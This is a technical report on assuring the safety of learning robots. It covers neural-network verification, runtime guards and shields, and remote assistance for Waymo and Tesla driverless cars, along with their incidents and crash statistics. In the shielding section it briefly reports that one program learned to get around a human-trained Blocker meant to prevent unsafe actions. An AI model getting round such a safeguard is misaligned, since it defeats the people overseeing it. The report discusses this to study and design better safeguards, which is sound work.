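Take a network of three neurons that slows a robot down when it drifts from the middle of a corridor. The input x is the robot's sideways position, from −1 metre at one wall to 1 metre at the other. Two neurons compute

> a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x).

The third adds them, and the robot reduces its speed by y = a + b metres per second. Neurons of this type, known as ReLUs, pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The robot must never slow down by more than 1.5 m/s.

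The simplest proof method tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. The proof fails because the upper bound is above 1.5, although the network never slows the robot by more than 1 m/s. The bound is too loose because it allows a and b to both be 1, which would require the robot to be at both walls at once.

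Splitting the region at x = 0 solves this. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and y is again at most 1. The requirement therefore holds at every position.

Each split settles whether a neuron is on or off. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. The paper's own method splits on a neuron only when it repeatedly fails to find consistent values without splitting. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

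### What verification tools can handle

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. The developers of ACAS Xu were considering replacing a 2 GB lookup table with 45 small networks, which need less than 3 MB of memory. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

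Earlier checks of the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks after a total of 4.6 days of computing, but ran out of time on the remaining four. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the lookup table, a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed.

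Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main competition, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The table shows its results on six of the tasks.

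| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Objects seen by an indoor robot | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

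The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its cases are easier because they allow only one pixel to change. Most vision-language-action models, which can have billions of parameters, are built on transformers, whose arithmetic is harder to bound. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 cases unsettled, although another tool, ACT, proved all 200.

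Most of the proofs about images also establish that the network gives the same answer when a picture changes very slightly. For the indoor robot, such a change can be a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. To test a failure detector, Xu and colleagues raised their simulated camera by 10 cm, 10,000 times as far. For traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found small pixel changes that led to a wrong answer in 36 of them.

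Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this has limits too. One such classifier in the competition correctly classified 83.5% of ordinary pictures. The verifier could prove for only 66% that the classifier would stay right if the brightness of every pixel changed by up to 2 levels out of 255.

Eight of the 13 verification tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers, which can change the result close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

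### Proofs about a robot with a camera

A proof about one output does not establish that an aircraft stays on the taxiway, because each command changes the camera's next image. To prove something about a whole journey, engineers must analyse the vehicle's motion and the camera as well. Motion follows known equations, but no formula gives the image a camera will take from a given position. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) points out that few studies handle camera images directly. Controllers that receive positions and speeds instead are relatively easy to verify.

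The usual solution is to replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for the taxiing task. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces an image for the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, so a verification tool can manage it.

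However, the two extra numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather or lighting a proof covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting. It reproduced camera images it was not trained on more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

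Akinwande and colleagues also developed a method for checking the whole loop of camera, controller and vehicle. It divides the possible starting states into cells and first simulates many journeys from each cell to look for a failure. If it finds none, it calculates bounds that contain every state the vehicle could reach at each step. These bounds get looser with each step, so for difficult cells the method also analyses several steps together and works backwards from the unsafe states.

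They tested this on a car that must brake for an obstacle. With an older, greyscale image generator, the new method resolved all the starting states, while an earlier method had left 38% unresolved. With the new generator and colour images, the new method resolved more than 80%. These figures do not measure how safe the car was, because "resolved" includes cells in which the method found a crash. The proofs apply to the real car only as far as the generated pictures match what its camera would see, so they do not cover low sun on a wet road if the generator never produces it.

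### Requirements that nobody can write down

Even with five numerical inputs, it is easy to write the wrong requirement. One of Katz and colleagues' requirements was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the requirement wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction, so after a turn they may continue to favour turning.

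When the input is a camera image, engineers cannot even state the requirement mathematically. The image-recognition network VGG16 takes in 150,528 numbers per picture, and no known formula over those numbers is true exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian. Engineers train networks to find pedestrians because they have no such formula. A closed lane is even harder to define, because it may be marked by cones, a handwritten sign or a police officer's gesture.

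An engineer could prove that a robot asks for help whenever its risk score exceeds a threshold. This would rule out a programming error, but the score could still be too low when the robot needs help. Whether it needs help depends on what its policy will do next and whether the supervisor would do better, which cannot be determined from the image alone.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the system so that proof applies to the parts whose requirements can be written down. A neural network turns the camera images into a list of objects, positions and speeds, and ordinary software uses that list to plan. Engineers can then prove that the planner stops for every pedestrian on the list. The proof does not cover pedestrians the network misses. An early system tested by Koopman's team, for example, had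 trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the network to output "unknown" when it is unsure, which requires it to detect its own uncertainty.

AI has begun to reduce the work of verification. Two researchers used the AI system Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 cases in the main competition without a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues also suggest using language models to draft requirements from technical documents, provided that something else checks the drafts. A computer-checked proof is equally reliable whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the check only confirms that the conclusion follows from the stated requirement and the model of the robot, so even if proofs took no effort, engineers would still have to get the requirement and the model right.

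### Proving a guard around the policy

Engineers can also leave the policy unverified and surround it with a simpler component that they can verify. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified fallback, and a rule that switches control to the fallback before the system leaves its safe range. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to work by Sha in 2001. Researchers have since extended it to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

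Suppose a delivery robot drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The guard checks the gap every 0.2 seconds. The policy can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². In the worst case, the policy accelerates until the next check, when the fallback takes over. The gap that the robot needs is

> v × T + ½ × a × T² + (v + a × T)² / (2 × b),

where v is the speed, T the time between checks, a the acceleration and b the braking rate. This gives 2 + 0.04 + 10.82 = 12.86 metres. If the gap is at least this long, the policy keeps control until the next check, and otherwise the fallback brakes.

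The proof takes a few lines. If the gap is long enough at one check, then whatever the policy does in the next 0.2 seconds, the robot will still have room to stop. If the gap is too short at the next check, the fallback uses that room to stop the robot. A robot that starts with a long enough gap therefore never hits the obstacle, regardless of how the policy works or how many parameters it has.

Shielding is a related method from reinforcement learning. A shield checks the policy's possible actions one by one and blocks only those after which the robot could no longer stop in time. With the same numbers, still at 10 m/s:

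| Gap to the obstacle | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 12.5 m | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| 11.5 m | blocked | blocked | allowed |

The policy therefore keeps some choice for longer than it does under Simplex. A shield can also operate during training, so that the robot can learn to avoid crashes without having any. The Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained had the same purpose, but it learned from a person's decisions, and one program learned to get around it. A shield calculated from equations of motion has no such gaps if the equations are right. However, a policy trained behind a shield may never learn to brake early by itself, so removing the shield later would be dangerous.

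A runtime guard limits the harm when a robot fails to ask for help. If the robot does not ask about a box in its path, the guard stops it before it hits the box, and the robot can then ask while standing still. A remote supervisor could not replace the guard, because they would usually answer too late. Developers can also count the times the guard stopped the robot when it had not asked for help first. Many of these stops will reveal missed requests that nobody would otherwise have found in the logs.

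### What the guard depends on

The braking proof assumes that the robot slows at 5 m/s². If the road is wet and the robot can brake only half as hard, it may still be moving at 7.4 m/s when it reaches the obstacle, even though the guard switched exactly when its rule required. Designers can assume a wet road at all times, but then a robot that can see 12.86 metres ahead must stay below about 7.1 m/s, even on dry days. Very cautious assumptions may make the guard stop the robot so often that its owner is tempted to relax them.

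The guard also needs an accurate measurement of the gap between the robot and any obstacle. A laser scanner's beam may pass through a glass door, so that the scanner reports open space behind it. Obstacles can also be hidden. At 10 m/s the robot needs 10 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. The designer therefore has to assume that someone might step out of any area hidden from the sensors, which slows the robot further.

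If the guard and the policy get the gap from the same camera network, both can miss the same obstacle. Grosvenor and colleagues describe a similar concern in nuclear plants, where a software fault can affect every identical copy of a control system at once. The established defence is to use differently designed components. In the delivery robot, the guard could use radar while the policy uses cameras.

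The fallback must be safe when the guard uses it. Braking is usually safe for a slow robot on an empty pavement, but less safe for a car with a lorry close behind. A drone cannot stop in mid-air when its battery is empty, and in 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. The designer therefore has to prove that a safe fallback is available in every state where the policy may operate, or keep the robot out of states where this cannot be proved.

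A guard protects only against dangers that its designer has expressed in measurable quantities, such as distance, speed, force or temperature. The surgical robot in Hoque and colleagues' cable experiment had such a guard, which kept its gripper away from the pegs. But a guard against heating metal in a microwave would have to detect metal, and one against feeding a person the wrong food would need information about their allergies. The specification problem applies again to such dangers, and safety once more depends on the policy's decisions and its requests for help.

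### The limits of recognising unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs seems to offer a way out, since the guard could switch to the fallback whenever the robot sees something new. There is a mathematical limit to how well this can work. Suppose the robot knows dry floors, and that pictures of wet floors overlap with pictures of dry ones by 70%, meaning that the two probability distributions have 70% of their probability in common. Then for any detector,

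> share of wet floors detected ≤ false-alarm rate on dry floors + 30%.

This is because any alarm on the overlapping pictures also counts as a false alarm on dry floors. Beyond those alarms, the detector can catch at most the remaining 30% of wet floors. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it therefore catches at most 35% and misses at least 65%. This holds even for an ideal detector that knows both distributions exactly. A better network cannot overcome the limit, but another sensor might, such as one that measures wheel slip.

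Real detectors have a further disadvantage because they must set their boundary from familiar examples alone. They have to accept nearly all of those examples, or the robot would hardly ever work, so they also accept any new danger that produces similar readings. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Ovadia and colleagues that uncertainty estimates become less reliable as data shift away from the training data, which is when a robot needs them most. The failure detector *SAFE* likewise did worse on new tasks than on familiar ones.

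A detector can also flag changes that do not matter. Grosvenor and colleagues describe how a vision system trained on summer pictures may behave differently once the leaves change colour, because it has learned to rely on irrelevant details. They argue that a model's confidence should count as evidence but never determine whether an action is safe. Their company, MSBAI, builds a system on this principle, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the mathematical limit supports it.

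### Adapting control outside the design domain

Some researchers try to keep a robot safe after it has left its operational design domain. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, present a method called SAVE and test it on a simulated autonomous ship. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, engineers divide the design domain into situations, for example by how many vessels of two types are nearby and how soon a collision could happen. Tests provide the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure.
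2. At sea, the software updates these probabilities from what the ship observes.
3. A program called a model checker calculates the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations.
4. If this exceeds a limit, the software marks the most dangerous situation as one from which the ship must not continue, and calculates again. It can exclude up to four situations in this way.

In the simulated ship, excluding a situation meant making an emergency stop. Vázquez and colleagues created 20 variants by randomly changing the probabilities. With a fixed controller, the ship exceeded at least one limit in all 20. SAVE brought it back within the limits in 14 and found no safe controller in the other six. The experiment demonstrates that a robot can recalculate its risks while it operates, though Vázquez and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

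The guarantee is weak because the limits in the test were very loose. The probability of a near collision within 50 situations had to stay below 95%, and the probability of having too little time to react had to stay below 99%. A ship with a 5% chance of a near collision at every change of situation would satisfy the first limit, since 1 − 0.95^50 is about 92%. Stricter limits would make the guarantee stronger, but SAVE would probably find a safe controller less often.

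SAVE also relies on the ship to detect other vessels, classify them and estimate their distance. Its situations describe only those vessels, so the calculation would leave out a shipping container drifting just below the surface. The ship could hit the container even if the guarantee held.

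## Records from deployed robots: driverless cars and remote helpers

Driverless taxis are probably the largest public trial of robots that ask people for help. They encounter situations that no simulator designer thought of. Passengers, police and regulators report some of what goes wrong, but the companies choose most of what they themselves publish.

Much of the public information about the remote helpers comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to each of seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the helpers of Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers about things such as an unusual road closure. The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to follow it. If nobody answers, it should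 make a safe stop, such as pulling off the freeway.

### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, calls its helpers remote assistance agents. Waymo's reply to Markey describes how they work:

1. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question. As a precaution, it may do this even when it could carry on confidently.
2. Software assigns the question to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
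3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle. On average, the answer reaches the car within seconds.
4. Meanwhile the car keeps driving itself. In the vast majority of cases, it resolves the question before an answer arrives.
5. If an answer does arrive, the car can use it, delay it or reject it. One car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it.
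6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

Remote helpers' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a route past an obstruction. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions and talks to the police. It can also use a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week, the cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. That makes one agent for every 43 cars and about 34 rides per agent per hour, so the agents could not have been driving the cars. They could still have answered many questions, since an agent who answered two a minute could handle three or four per ride.

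About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels only about 1.6 metres in the extra tenth of a second, so the seconds an agent spends looking at the scene matter far more than the extra delay. In its defence, Waymo says agents play no part in avoiding collisions, which the car has to do by itself whether or not anyone answers.

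The agents do not watch the cars between requests. This lets 70 people serve 3,000 cars, but agents will not notice a car that should have asked for help and did not. Waymo has to find such cases afterwards in its recordings, or hear about them from passengers and the police.

### What Tesla does differently

Tesla's reply describes a similar queue of requests for its driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, but its helpers can do more. They can change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. A helper can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets a helper move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

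| Company | Can a helper drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | no | not disclosed |
| May Mobility | no | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Tesla | yes, at up to 10 mph | not disclosed |
| Waymo | no, apart from the 2 mph tool | median 150 ms or 250 ms |
| Zoox | no | at worst 333 ms |

Delay matters more for Tesla's method because the helper steers the car using slightly delayed video. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to reach a pedestrian who has just stepped out. Tesla limits the speed and checks the connection quality before accepting commands. Helpers who only give advice avoid this problem, but they cannot free a car whose software rejects every path they suggest.

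### What the companies withheld

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene. Aurora replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that the figures change quickly, are not comparable between companies and could mislead people. Waymo called its figures trade secrets, but disclosed that requests per mile had fallen.

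Markey's office treats frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than the companies suggest. Waymo replies that the raw number is unimportant because its cars resolve most requests themselves. Waymo has a point, since a car that asks often may be cautious. But a falling request rate doesn't prove progress, because the rate would also fall if the cars became worse at noticing trouble. More useful figures would be the share of answers that changed what the car did, the share that were wrong, the longest waits, and the number of cases in which reviewers later decided that the car should have asked for help. Markey requested the first of these figures and a list of incidents to which remote help had contributed, but Waymo withheld both.

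Waymo cites a 2025 check by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which spent several days at one of Waymo's assistance centres and confirmed that its practices followed the industry's own guidelines. This is evidence that Waymo trains agents and organises their work as it describes, but it does not measure how often they are wrong. Waymo also tests agents on recordings of real events and scores samples of their work, so it presumably has an estimate of their error rate, but it has not published one.

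The companies all gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of an incident in Austin.

### A good question and a wrong answer

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. Its flashing red lights and two extended stop arms meant that drivers had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what happened from video. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

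The car's rule for requesting help worked here, since the car had stopped, was unsure, and asked about the right thing. The help made the result worse, because the car would have broken no law if it had waited for the bus to leave. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. A missing licence and a slow connection both remain possible causes, but Waymo's use of staff abroad cannot explain the mistake, because the agent was in Michigan.

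The Austin case also suggests a limit to the assurance that cars ignore bad advice. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, because it has its own evidence of the danger. In Austin, the car asked for help because its own evidence was not enough to settle the matter. A car in that position has little basis for rejecting the answer, so the assurance is weakest for the questions on which cars most need help.

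Designers could make the rule for accepting an answer depend on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would have delayed the car by a minute or so. The car could ask a second agent before acting on a "no", though both agents would see the same images and might make the same mistake.

Waymo's cars had already passed school buses for a different reason. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the problem began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software wrongly classed them as being in its way. Waymo's cars received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo had replaced the software in all 3,067 affected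 cars by 17 November.

An update had thus introduced a dangerous behaviour, which is the risk with any retrained policy. The January incident came two months after the repair, which could not have prevented an agent from giving a wrong answer. When the NTSB published its preliminary report on 3 March 2026, it had not yet determined the probable cause and was also investigating similar incidents in Austin.

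### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

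The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One or more of the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

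A simple queue shows how this can happen to a company that normally has plenty of staff. Waymo has not published its request rates, so all the rates here are invented. Suppose each of the 70 agents can answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. On an ordinary day, each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, or 50 a minute across the fleet. The agents are then busy just over a third of the time.

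If the power fails and 1,000 cars each start sending a question every five minutes, they send 200 questions a minute. The other 2,000 cars still send 33, which brings the total to 233, and the backlog grows by 93 a minute. After five minutes, about 465 cars are waiting, and a new question waits more than three minutes for an answer.

The backlog does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting does not ask again. It levels off when the wait is long enough to slow the questions down to the rate at which agents answer them. If W is the wait in minutes, this happens when

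> 1,000 / (5 + W) + 2,000 / (60 + W) = 140,

which gives a wait of about 4.2 minutes. Each car in the blackout then drives for five minutes and stands still for more than four. If the agents share one queue, cars in cities with normal power have to wait just as long.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the agents work. Dark junctions full of confused drivers are hard to judge, so each answer might take twice as long. The agents could then answer only 70 questions a minute, and the wait would rise to nearly 18 minutes. The cars in the blackout would stand still almost four-fifths of the time, and by blocking the road they would make the scenes around them even harder to judge.

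If agents answered at the original speed, 117 of them could keep up with 233 questions a minute. If all 3,000 cars were asking every five minutes, the company would need 300 agents. The number of agents a fleet needs therefore depends on how many cars can need help at the same time, which can't be determined from an average request rate. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of agents to cars or when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA.

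Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. It has also introduced a system for dealing with urgent problems first. Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but each car will rely more on its own judgement. This is safe if the confirmations were mostly unnecessary. The 7,000 crossings suggest that many were, though Waymo has not published how often an agent's answer stopped a car from making a mistake.

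The blackout also exposed a problem with how the cars stop when they need help. Smith, a legal scholar, objects in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* to cars that wait for help in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not have stopped. The industry classes a car as level 4 if it can deal with its own failures without a driver, within its operational design domain. Smith says a car that just pauses in traffic until somebody helps arguably belongs in level 3, where the system still depends on a person. He also points out that some of the cars were blocking each other, so agents may need to free one car before they can free the next. A system that treats every request separately would not account for that order.

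### Cars in closed freeway lanes

On 9 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. A day later, another Waymo car encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that somebody can clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

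California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department said it did so because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

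On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls of its fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for driving into closed freeway lanes, which had happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected that fault with new software. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy for driving into closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways for the time being.

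The November incidents were the latest in a series. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, lists six events in April in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger describes a ride that month in which the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", with the police following.

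Waymo stopped freeway trips again, updated the software in 3,871 cars and resumed the trips on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down near them. Within about three months, cars were entering closed lanes again. The update may have made such mistakes rarer without eliminating them, but the number of freeway miles the cars drove in that time, which is needed to check this, is not public. Continued mistakes are to be expected given Koopman's long tail, since there are many ways to close a lane.

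The published accounts do not establish whether the November cars asked for help, so these incidents should not be recorded as proven missed requests. The filing on the earlier incidents offers some clues. It attributes them to cars either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no reason to ask about it. The June remedy also included "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that had entered a construction zone, which suggests that agents had previously been able to do little for them.

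If the November cars also failed to recognise the closures, they would not have asked for the help they needed. More agents, faster links and better training would have made no difference, because nobody would have received a question. In Austin the car at least recognised that something about the bus needed checking. If the November cars did ask, the answers were wrong or came too late, and the remedy would be different. Waymo's records should show whether the cars asked, and publishing this would tell outsiders more about the safety of its request rule than publishing the total number of requests.

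A robot can also recognise a hazard and still respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane.

Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). This means a person must again watch for mistakes that the car does not report.

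### How good the crash record is

Waymo's overall crash record looks very good. In its reply to Markey, the company says its rate of crashes with serious or worse injuries was 90% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles and was claiming a thirteenfold reduction. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

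All these figures come from Waymo, but outsiders can check much of the crash count because American companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to the federal regulator, and Waymo does not redact its descriptions of what happened. The human crash rate used for comparison is harder to establish, because it requires estimating how many crashes people would have had on the same roads at the same times of day. A citywide figure for human drivers is only a rough guide if the driverless cars avoid certain roads or stop operating in bad conditions.

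The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. An average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars with poor brakes. Beating that average is good for public safety, but it does not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person in an equally modern vehicle, who would be the fairer comparison for a professional taxi service.

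Serious crashes are also rare enough for chance to affect the percentages. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 such crashes over some distance, and the driverless cars had three. The reduction is 90%, but a count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the real reduction could be between 71% and 98%. Even the low end would be a large improvement, but the apparent progress from 90% to 95% is much less certain. For deaths, the 170 million miles reported in June were short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

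The crash rate also reflects any crashes that the cars' remote helpers prevent, so it doesn't show how well the cars would do if the link failed or the helpers were busy. Markey's office similarly criticises the companies for crediting their technology with removing human error while keeping secret how much people help.

Crash statistics also leave out most of the failures described here. The car in Austin hit nobody, the cars in the closed lanes hit nothing, and the ambulance in San Francisco lost 40 minutes without a collision. A comparison of crash rates would not include a patient who died because of such a delay.

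### Why a safe average can hide a dangerous exception

A driverless car can be much safer than human drivers on average but much more dangerous in a few rare situations. In this invented example, driverless cars and human drivers each cover 100 million miles, and one mile in 10,000 includes something unusual, such as a closed lane with workers in it.

| | Miles | Serious crashes, human drivers | Serious crashes, driverless cars |
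|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99,990,000 | 19.9 | 1.5 |
| Unusual situations | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 20 | 2 |

The driverless cars have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but in unusual situations they are five times as dangerous. Those situations make up 0.01% of the miles and cause a quarter of the cars' crashes.

This might not appear in the record for a long time, since there is a 43% chance that the cars would have had no crash of this kind in 170 million miles. A regulator who waited for injuries before acting could therefore have waited through Waymo's whole history up to June 2026. The near misses in the closed lanes were much more frequent, so they are better evidence about this danger than the crash rate is.

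The average also depends on how common the unusual situations are. If they became ten times as frequent, the driverless cars in the example would have 6.5 serious crashes and the human drivers 20.9. The driverless cars' advantage would shrink from 90% to 69% with no change in the software. Waymo was planning to launch in more than 20 cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo, according to The American Bazaar. Each new city has its own road signs, police gestures and ways of closing a lane, so a crash rate measured in Phoenix and San Francisco may not apply there.

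The risk also falls on different people. In the example, passengers and other road users are much safer overall, but road workers face five times the danger from each driverless car passing through their site. California's freeway ban addressed that danger directly and let the cars keep driving on city streets, where most of their good record comes from.

Mistakes are also more likely to cluster in a fleet than among human drivers. One driver misreading a row of cones does not make other drivers more likely to misread it, but Waymo's cars run the same software, and seven of them drove into closed lanes on 18 May.

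## What regulators and certifiers accept in critical systems

Waymo corrected several faults after its cars were already carrying passengers, but an aircraft maker has to convince an authority that its aircraft is safe before carrying passengers. What a learning robot may do in a critical system therefore depends on what evidence the authority in that field accepts and how much it requires in advance.

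### How engineers get conventional software approved

Aviation has one of the strictest systems. Engineers start from the worst effect that a failure could have. For a large airliner, this determines both a target rate and an assurance level:

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
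| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

The rate applies to a whole function, including its wiring and pumps. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test software long enough to measure the lowest of these rates. Authorities therefore check how engineers built the software, more strictly at the higher levels.

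*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that American and European authorities both accept the DO-178C standard for airborne software. Engineers must connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they measure how much of the code the tests run. Suppose the requirement is "brake if the gap is below 10 metres". Tests at 9 and 11 metres run the branch that brakes and the branch that doesn't. If a reviewer finds a third branch that no test has run, either a requirement is missing or the branch should not be there.

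### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The requirements for a trained network lie partly in its data. Nobody writes a requirement to "recognise a person carrying a ladder", so if the training pictures include no such people, the gap won't appear in any document. Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of the network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers acting together.

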